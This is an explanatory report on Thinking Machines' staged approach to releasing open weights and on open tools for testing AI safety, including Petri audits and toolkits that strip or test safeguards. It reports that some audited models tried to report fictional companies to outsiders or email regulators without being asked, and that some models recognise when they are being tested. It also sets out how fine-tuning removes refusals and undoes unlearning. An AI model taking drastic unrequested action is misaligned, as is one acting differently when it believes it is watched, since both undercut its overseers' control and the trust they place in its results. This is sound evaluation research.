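Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, argues that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. The company proposes to widen access in stages, choosing at each one "the most open option the evidence supports".

Hosted fine-tuning would come between query access and published weights. Users can train the model with their own data, loss and training program, and the company says this gives them most of the benefits of openness. They can do more harm than with queries alone, but less than with published weights, because the provider keeps its controls.

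Under the proposal, defenders would query the model early to find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders would fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers would get white-box access. The public would get monitored access before any release of the weights. The weights might be released later, when defences have improved, or not at all.

OpenAI delayed a release for similar reasons in 2019. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati worked there when the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse.

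Thinking Machines' evidence for a fine-tuning stage is mixed. The best example is the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The company also cites gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI made without any hosted service. It cites studies of how shallow refusals are, but these relied on access to the models' internals, which hosted fine-tuning does not provide. The accidental discovery of emergent misalignment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service is stronger evidence.

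A hosted stage could also show the company how people misuse a model before it releases the weights. But it would probably reveal careless misuse more than serious plans, because someone who wants to cause great harm has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights, especially if the company has announced a release date.

The proposal's main weakness, which the company acknowledges, is that it sets no threshold for moving to the next stage. The proposal leaves open what evidence would justify wider access, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause a release and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular release followed the policy. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for High capability were a milder form of this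 problem.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling without these stages. It published the weights and made the model available on Tinker on the same day, July 15, 2026, about two weeks before it published its proposal. The model has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), running the uncompressed version takes at least two terabytes of memory on specialised processors. Few outside researchers have that much, so for many of them Tinker is more useful than the download.

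Thinking Machines' own tests covered general misuse, dangerous knowledge and skills in fields such as biology and hacking, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company reports that Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI tested general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
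- FAR.AI tested dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.
- Apollo Research tested whether the model schemes, sabotages its work or recognises that it is in a test.

The company summarizes the testers' findings in one sentence, without figures. It says they found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow and, where they examined safeguards, found none meaningfully weaker than those of such models.

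Thinking Machines also made helpful-only versions of both models and tested them for dangerous abilities. With refusals removed, the models did not show substantially greater ability, and their results were still comparable to those of existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond what those existing models posed.

This test was less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines describes training its versions only to comply, not to improve at biology or hacking. The difference may not matter much in biology, where the extra training was not the main reason gpt-oss improved. But the test provides little evidence of what a skilled team with specialist data could do with Inkling. The company also published no scores for its helpful-only versions, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was.

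The scores Thinking Machines did publish are for the models with refusals intact. On FORTRESS, a test that includes both harmful requests and similar harmless ones, Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests and 95.9% on the harmless ones (higher is better on both). Four of the five other open-weight models in the comparison scored 6 to 42 points lower on the harmful requests, and the fifth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored about the same. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful requests but only 55.1% on the harmless ones, which suggests that it refuses many harmless requests. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports 71.6% and 96.9% for the smaller model. These results matter for businesses that use the models as released, but they are nearly irrelevant to deliberate misuse because, as the company acknowledges, users can remove the refusals.

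The company's conclusion is still plausible. GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored higher than Inkling on all seven reasoning and coding tests in Inkling's model card, so someone looking for a capable model to misuse already had a better one. But outsiders have little information for checking the more specific claims about biology and hacking. In *Inkling*, the programmer Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American AI companies.

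### Inkling 2 Small

Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights, is much more capable than the first models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 points on an index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. Its score rose from 5% to 46% on a test of automating tasks and from 5% to 25% on a coding test. It would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were public.

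Thinking Machines says in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it is following the approach it set out in July. From November 5, customers could query and fine-tune Inkling 2 Small on Tinker but could not download their fine-tuned versions. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside organisations had finished their safety tests. Some people had already used early versions in the coding tool OpenCode, under the name Fledge-Alpha, but the company ran that trial to measure coding performance.

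| Model | Date announced | Access that day | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15, 2026 | Tinker and download | Same day |
| Inkling-Small | July 15, 2026 | Preview | July 30, after testing |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5, 2026 | Tinker only | Planned for the following week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20, 2026 | Tinker and download | Same day |

The July proposal recommends fine-tuning access for vetted defenders, but Tinker no longer had a waitlist, so the public got access at the same time. A week is also very short for defenders to find weaknesses and patch their systems, and for researchers to design, run and analyse fine-tuning experiments, as the proposal expects them to do in such a stage.

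Thinking Machines made the release conditional on completing the tests, but did not say what results would stop it. The company may well have been ready to cancel the release after a bad result. But a company that has announced a date is under some pressure to keep it, and that pressure would be easier to resist if the company had published beforehand what results would stop the release.

The added risk may have been small regardless, because people could soon download a model that seems more capable. In the company's own test of optimising code for AI processors, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 of 69 tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in the same month, solved 60.5. This is weak evidence about ability in hacking and biology.

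The company does not use a hosted stage for every model. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the company's next model can run on a laptop, and people could download the weights on the day of the announcement.

### The safety research grants

Much of the evidence needed for a release threshold does not exist yet. On August 24, 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. Egler and colleagues spent an average of $120 to train each test model at OpenAI. At that price, $50,000 would pay for about 400 models, though Tinker's prices differ.

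Some of the research the company seeks would make models safer to publish, such as work on training a model's defensive cybersecurity skills without improving its offensive ones, finding hazardous material in training data, and making safeguards tamper-resistant. The company also wants to know when narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly, as in emergent misalignment, and whether ordinary fine-tuning could do this by accident. Another topic is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its trainers intended.

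The most useful work for release decisions would estimate how much safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or effort. With that estimate, a developer could set a limit in advance, such as not publishing any model that an attacker with a given level of resources could make dangerous. The company also asks whether small, cheap experiments can predict the results of expensive ones.

Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), participants own their papers and datasets, and the company encourages them to publish under an open licence. But before publishing, they must submit any work that mentions the company, or that uses or builds on its materials, and wait for written approval. Those materials include components of the company's services, and the grant consists of Tinker credits, so nearly every paper that describes its methods properly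 would need approval.

The terms don't set a deadline for the company's answer or specify the grounds on which it may refuse. Researchers also need the company to approve any acknowledgement of the programme's support, including its wording, although many journals require authors to disclose their funding. A company might reasonably ask to see a paper early so that it can fix a security flaw or remove dangerous details. A fixed review period and a short list of permitted objections would allow this without giving the company a veto.

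The company also receives a permanent, irrevocable licence to use the work for any legal purpose, including training its models. This is a smaller threat to independence, since anyone could use openly licensed work in most of the same ways. But the licence covers unpublished work too, and the company owes participants no confidentiality. It could therefore use a result that it refuses to let researchers publish.

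Government employees cannot apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution. This excludes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the main public bodies testing open-weight models. Universities and other organisations can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the standard terms. Those with enough bargaining power should ask for the right to publish.

The approval requirement does not show that Thinking Machines has blocked or will block a paper, but it leaves readers unable to know which results, if any, are missing. A funded study that finds a weakness in Inkling is credible because the company had a reason to suppress it and did not, while a set of funded studies that finds few weaknesses is much harder to interpret. Researchers who pay for Tinker themselves do not need approval, but they must still follow its usage policy.

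### A seller of fine-tuning judging its own models

Fortune (2026) reported at Inkling's launch that Thinking Machines did not aim to make money from the model. The company's revenue came from Tinker, which it sells to customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Thinking Machines therefore profits when more people fine-tune models, and it also decides whether its own models are safe to fine-tune.

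The company has commercial reasons both to publish a model's weights and to hold them back. A popular open-weight model attracts people who may customise it on Tinker, but once the weights are public, competitors can offer fine-tuning too. The conflict of interest is clearer in the hosted stage, because opening a new model to all paying customers at once brings in more revenue than admitting a few vetted defenders, and strict screening drives some customers away. Outside testers reduce the problem only if they can publish their findings and the company has said in advance which findings would change its decision.

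Downloads weaken the company's control even before it publishes its own weights. Under Tinker's terms, the company may let customers download certain open-weight models from other companies, along with the changes the customers have trained. With LoRA, those changes are the small matrices B and A, which a customer can add to a public copy of the original model and then run where it can't be monitored.

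These models were already public, so Tinker does not release any new weights. But it gives people the computing power to retrain a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking, which few could otherwise afford to do. This helps safety researchers as much as it helps people who want to remove a model's refusals.

The ban on downloads kept fine-tuned versions of Inkling 2 Small under the company's control only until the weights were public, when customers would be able to download their checkpoints. Someone who removed the model's refusals during the hosted stage could therefore keep the result on Tinker and download it later, unless the company found it first. The company's last chance to stop a harmful version is just before the download, but its terms of use do not require it to check.

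## Inspect and Petri, two open evaluation tools

A researcher who fine-tunes a model on a service such as Tinker still has to measure what the training changed. Two free programs can do much of the measuring. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one AI model to play out invented situations with another and look for bad behaviour. Both are open source, so researchers can copy and change them, and can keep using them even if the developers stop work. OpenAI has set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for Evals, its own testing product, and customers cannot keep it running themselves.

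Inspect is suited to measuring known behaviours and Petri to searching for unexpected ones. Petri's scores are harder to interpret because they depend on which models act as auditor and judge, and the tested model can often detect that the situation is staged.

### One Inspect test from question to score

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and runs many of its own tests of leading models on it, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. UK AISI's *Tutorial* includes a small test of cybersecurity advice. One item asks how to store passwords securely for a login system, and the reference answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt.

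The solver tells the model that it is a security expert who should answer in a few words, then sends the question and collects the reply. Suppose the model recommends storing the passwords as "salted bcrypt hashes". The scorer gives the question, the reply and the reference answer to a grading model, which marks the reply correct even though its wording differs from the reference answer. Inspect repeats this for every question, reports the share of correct answers, and saves each exchange in a log that the researcher can read.

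Unless the researcher names another model as the grader, the tested model grades its own answers. This is a particular problem after fine-tuning, because the training may have changed how the model grades as well as how it answers. A researcher comparing two versions of a model should use the same separate grader for both.

Some tests need no grading model. In a hacking challenge, Inspect gives the model access to an isolated computer to find a hidden piece of text, and the scorer checks whether the model's answer contains it. The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made tests, and Inspect can run them on models from over 20 providers or on a downloaded model.

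Inspect also works with Tinker. Thinking Machines' *Evaluations*, a page of Tinker's documentation, explains how to use a script in the company's public code to run Inspect tests on a customer's fine-tuned model. The sample command tests instruction-following and general knowledge, not refusals, so customers have to add safety tests themselves. Tinker's terms ban benchmarking, but the ban presumably does not cover such tests.

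### An invented example of safety tuning

In a hypothetical example, a university group fine-tunes an open-weight model on examples of refusals so that it will refuse more harmful requests. Before and after training, the group uses Inspect to test the model on two sets of 200 requests that are not in the training data. One set contains harmful requests, and the other contains harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

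| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answers harmfully | 24 of 200 (12%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | 8 of 200 (4%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

The group cut harmful answers by three quarters, but the model now refuses more than five times as many of the harmless requests. Part of the apparent gain in safety may come from a general reluctance to answer, with little improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the group published only the harmful-compliance rate, readers would not see the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

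Neither change is likely due to chance. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the group treats the two runs as independent samples, harmful compliance fell by 9 percentage points, give or take about 5, and over-refusal rose by 18 points, give or take about 6.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what users ask. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 500 are harmless but sound risky, and the model never refuses the rest. Tuning lowers the number of harmful answers from 12 to 3 and raises the number of wrongly refused requests from 20 to 110. The model refuses ten more harmless requests for every harmful answer it avoids. Most people would accept that if the harmful answers were about biological weapons, but perhaps not if they were rude jokes. The group could add harmless requests that sound risky, paired with helpful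 answers, to its training data and then run both tests again.

### How a Petri audit works

Both of the group's tests measure behaviour it already knew to look for. Petri can also search for behaviour that nobody has written a test for. The researcher starts with a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation and what to look for. One of the built-in seeds tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode.

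In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model tests another model, called the target. The auditor plans the conversation, invents the user and writes the target's standing instructions. If the target uses a tool, for instance to search a company's email, the auditor makes up the result. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. The conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default.

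A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery, concerning behaviour and awareness of being tested. It cites particular messages to support each score. The researcher can sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones first. Petri runs on Inspect. A full audit with its 170 or more seeds usually takes a few hours.

Because the auditor keeps trying until something works, a high score shows that someone could draw out the behaviour, but not how often ordinary users would see it. The auditor also adapts to each target, so no two models face the same questions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a way to use Petri's questions in a fixed test that allows models to be compared. To check whether their fine-tuned models showed an unwanted trait outside the subject they had been trained on, the researchers ran 20 Petri conversations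 with each of several models. They kept the 50 prompts per model that had drawn the most concerning answers, then gave the whole collection to every model, including one without fine-tuning.

Bloom, another open tool from Anthropic, measures one behaviour in depth. According to Anthropic, the researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom works out what to measure and writes a set of scenarios. In the version that now comes with Petri, it also writes a scoring guide. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that Petri's auditor then runs the scenarios and its judge scores the results.

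### The first study of 14 models

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models had the worst, at 0.42 to 0.44. Anthropic called the results very provisional. Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which made its score harder to compare with the others.

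The individual transcripts were more informative than the ranking. In several, the target model worked for a fictional company, found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's documents and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic changed one part of the situation at a time and found that models did this less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. But some models tried to report companies even for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they were following the pattern of a story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, a test that reads like a story may itself provoke the behaviour.

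### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, included two changes meant to make the tests less obvious. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages before it reached the target, and triggered a rewrite if the message was implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding details such as names and places and making opportunities for bad behaviour less conspicuous.

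On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the score for test awareness by a median of 47.3%, so a score of 0.30 would fall to about 0.16. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. The score reflects only suspicions that the model states. A drawback of the changes was that some models overlooked the subtler opportunities and so never faced the choice being tested.

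Version 3.0, released in May 2026, separated the auditor and target into components that users can change independently. It also introduced Dish, an add-on that runs the target inside real software, such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. Meridian Labs explains that the target then gets the same instructions and tools as in everyday use, while the auditor plays the human user.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured how much such methods help. They tested Dish and critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message and improves them with feedback from a copy of the target. They then showed a model one transcript from an audit and one from real use and asked which was more realistic. The table shows how often each model chose the audit. A model that could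 not tell the two apart would choose it about half the time.

| Model | Ordinary Petri → with critique refinement | Ordinary Petri → with Dish (coding tasks only) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods help, but even the best result is far from 50%. These figures probably overstate the problem in one respect, because a model that can identify the audit when asked may not notice it unprompted.

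Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 refused the obviously harmful requests in ordinary audits, but in realistic ones it often complied when the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer. GPT-5.5 behaved better in realistic audits because much of its bad behaviour in ordinary ones was taking drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits gave it less cause to do so. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

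Models may always be able to tell some tests from real use. AISI built an evaluation on top of Petri to find out whether models would sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could barely distinguish its simulated versions of ordinary coding tasks from real ones. But when asked, the two newest Claude models could tell the sabotage tests from real use. The simulation was convincing, so the models probably recognized the tests from the situation itself, since a sabotage test has to offer the model something to sabotage.

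### What else affects a Petri score

A clean result covers only the behaviour that the seeds and scoring rules address. *Distill to Detect* (2026) warns that Petri's default settings under-report a model's hidden preferences, because the auditor is not instructed to look for them and the judge does not score them. The researchers had to replace both the seeds and the scoring.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor draws out can also depend on the background material it receives. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) found that an auditor rewarded using a score derived from Petri learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and kept false alarms low by including models with nothing to find.

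*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) examined these effects in SimpleAudit, a smaller open tool that also uses an auditor and a judge. The tested model influenced the score most, but the auditor and the judge each mattered considerably too. A judge with 4 billion weights passed or rated as low severity 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as serious. For judges with 35 and 122 billion weights, the figure was about 10%. Single runs were also unreliable. For safety-trained models, one run typically differed by 8.3 points out of 100 from the combined result of ten runs. Petri passed the same checks as SimpleAudit, so its scores reflect real differences between models, but a researcher should repeat each audit and report which auditor and judge were used.

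### The transfer to Meridian Labs

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit that also works on Inspect (Mitchell, 2026: *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as "neutral and credible". The concern about neutrality was reasonable, because Anthropic had written the scenarios and scoring rules, and its own model had ranked first in the initial study.

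Since the transfer to Meridian Labs, Anthropic no longer controls changes to the software, but it still influences what Petri measures because the original seeds and scoring rules came from the company. The examples in Meridian Labs' documentation also use Claude models as both auditor and judge. According to Gautam and colleagues, model judges are known to favour their own output, so this could help Claude when it is the target.

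Users can reduce this risk without relying on Petri's maintainers by reading the scoring rules, writing their own seeds and using judges from several companies. In January 2026, Anthropic had three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, each score all the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well, which makes it less likely that a biased judge explains Claude's good results. But even with a neutral tool, a company can publish only the audits that suit it.

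### The closure of OpenAI's Evals

OpenAI's Evals offered a dashboard and a programming interface for testing models, but it ran on OpenAI's own platform. On June 3, 2026, the company told customers it was closing Evals. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests became read-only on October 31, and the service was due to shut down on November 30. OpenAI recommended moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool.

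AISI published a new version of Inspect on the day customers lost the ability to edit their tests in Evals. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for an error with Claude models that Inspect did not recognise. Open software needs this upkeep because companies keep changing their models and interfaces. If AISI and Meridian Labs stopped providing it, others could take over using the public code, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can do that for Evals.

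### How public tests can help the wrong people

A public safety test can show someone who has tried to remove a model's refusals whether the attempt worked. Gautam and colleagues checked SimpleAudit by comparing safety-trained models with copies whose refusals had been removed. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one from each, the safety-trained model had between an 89% and 100% chance of scoring higher. Safety researchers need a test that can make this distinction, so no change in design would keep the information from an attacker. But the test helps attackers only modestly, because typing in a few harmful questions will usually show whether a model still refuses. Toolkits that remove the safeguards help attackers much more.

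Developers can also train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, so that it scores well on those questions without being safer in general. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. Tools such as Bloom can help by writing new scenarios, but results from different scenarios are harder to compare.

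The third danger is that a test set may itself contain hazardous information. A list of expert questions about making a biological weapon may show a reader which steps are difficult, and the reference answers may explain how to overcome them. This danger comes from particular test sets, not from Inspect, which contains no such knowledge and can run a secret test as easily as a public one.

One response is to keep the test questions secret, which makes it harder to train models on them. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, scores models in its AILuminate safety benchmark on secret prompts and publishes separate prompts for practice. However, outsiders cannot check the quality of the secret prompts, and a company that hosts a closed model can see every question a tester sends to it.

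Another response is to mark test files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests from 2022, includes a unique string of characters in its files for this purpose. The mark works only if developers use it. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results.

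For hazardous material, the better choice is to control who gets access. SecureBio did not publish the full set of questions in its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, but shared them with selected organisations. Marking the questions would not have helped, since people can still read marked questions. But gated access can exclude researchers who have no connection to the organisation in charge, and some of them may be the most likely to find faults in the test.

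Nobody appears to have traced a case of real-world misuse to Inspect, Petri or a published safety test. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because if someone removes a model's refusals, the modified model carries no record of the tests they used. Researchers may be blocked sooner than attackers. Meridian Labs warns Petri's users that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, but someone testing a downloaded model does not face this risk.

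## Open toolkits that test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Inspect and Petri usually test a model as its developer released it. But people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the developer also needs to know how it behaves without them. Two free toolkits measure this. The nonprofit FAR.AI released the Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025, and researchers at FAR.AI, the University of Waterloo and several other institutions published TamperBench in 2026. Both toolkits have to remove a model's safeguards to test it, so they include code for this that anyone can download.

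These tests have found no trained safeguard that withstands a determined attacker without badly damaging the model. Leaving hazardous material out of the pretraining data has held up much longer, but a model trained this way can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. Publishing the toolkits has probably added little risk so far, because people could already remove safeguards by other means. That could change if developers start to rely on safeguards that are hard to remove.

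### What prompts miss

Testers can never show that a model is unable to do something dangerous through prompts alone, because they can't try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers also change the model itself, to put it under more stress than ordinary users will. The proposal borrows a principle from engineering, where buildings have to withstand several times the expected load.

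They tried this on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Using eight unlearning methods, they made 64 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that seemed to have lost specialised biology knowledge, and added one version that other researchers had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six attacks that change the model's weights or internal activity. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, where guessing gives a score of about 25%.

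| Unlearning method | Biology score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The best prompt attack on representation rerouting raised the score by only two points, so an evaluator who could only use prompts would have concluded that the method had worked. But changing the model brought back nearly all the lost knowledge. Fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer could undo every method that left the model usable, where a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of text. That is probably too little training to teach the subject from scratch, which suggests that the knowledge had been in the model all along.

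On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, which makes it useful for closed models too. The five exceptions show that this estimate is not a firm upper limit. The evidence is also limited because all the models came from the same original.

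### How the safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. A model is dangerous in this sense if it both knows the answers and is willing to give them, so the toolkit multiplies two rates:

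effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The toolkit measures accuracy using the WMDP multiple-choice questions and compliance using a separate set of 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which the team published without answers. Ideally, one test would measure both, using truly dangerous questions with answers from experts, but the team knew of no such test, and publishing one would be hazardous.

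It then tested ten models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). In the Llama family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The developers' safety training had evidently made the models less willing to answer without reducing their knowledge.

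To see why the gap grows with size, suppose removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The smallest model's score rises from 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 to 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, a gap of about 0.50. The largest model's score rises from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. With safeguards intact, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only the released versions would not notice that the bigger ones had become more dangerous.

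The measure is crude, since a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing a quarter of the answers correctly. The team also warns that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on related subjects, in which case the measure overestimates the danger. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, because a model that never refused anything has a gap of zero. The score after safeguards are removed therefore matters more than the gap when deciding whether to publish weights.

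When the toolkit came out, its developers had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with safeguards removed. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported on its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that, as of March 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since tested helpful-only versions of its Inkling models.

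### What TamperBench found

The Safety Gap Toolkit measures what remains once safeguards are gone, while *TamperBench* measures how well they resist removal and lets researchers compare defences. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used *TamperBench* to compare 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

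The team ran nine attacks on each model, seven representing deliberate misuse and two representing ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. They scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. For each pairing of model and attack, the software tried 40 variations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model, excluding models that lost more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the results would be misleading. One version of Qwen3-8B reached a high harmfulness score while its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model damaged that badly is unlikely to help anyone do harm.

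Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence. The choice of attack made fairly little difference, so an attacker doesn't need to find the best one. Averaged over all the models, the most damaging attack scored 0.84 and the next five scored between 0.76 and 0.82. Ordinary fine-tuning did much less damage, averaging 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

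Two of the five defended models showed some improvement.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst-case harmfulness after attack | General knowledge score before attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

CRL helped against ordinary fine-tuning, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26, but hardly helped against deliberate attacks. Two of the TamperBench researchers had helped develop CRL, so they had no reason to make it look weak. TAR did better against attacks, but the model had lost more than half of its general knowledge score before any attack. Some of that loss came from not answering in the required format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%.

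The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. Four left the average harmfulness after deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still succeeded. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

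Some of these defences were meant for weaker attacks, so the team also tested them against one. After the team tuned a defence called Booster against this weaker attack, the score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full-strength attack, every model scored at least 0.82, even with the tuned defences. These defences may help by slowing down someone with little data or patience, but a developer could not use them to justify releasing a dangerous model.

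Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. After tampering, Qwen3 chat models were generally less harmful than their base models, while Llama chat models were slightly more harmful than theirs, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. In a smaller experiment with larger models, one attack brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

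These scores depend on the grader, as in other studies of refusals. With a different grading model, TAR averaged 0.41 after deliberate attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, a much bigger benefit than the main grader showed. Neither grader checks whether a harmful answer is correct. TamperBench can therefore show that a safeguard has failed, but a test of knowledge is still needed to show how much that matters.

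### Training a model against simulated attacks

TAR, which resisted attacks best among the five ready-made defended models in TamperBench, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeat a cycle hundreds of times. The program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model briefly, as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the attacked version is. It then adjusts the original weights in a direction that should make the next simulated attack less successful. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

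λ₁ · (average of U(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ · R(θ),

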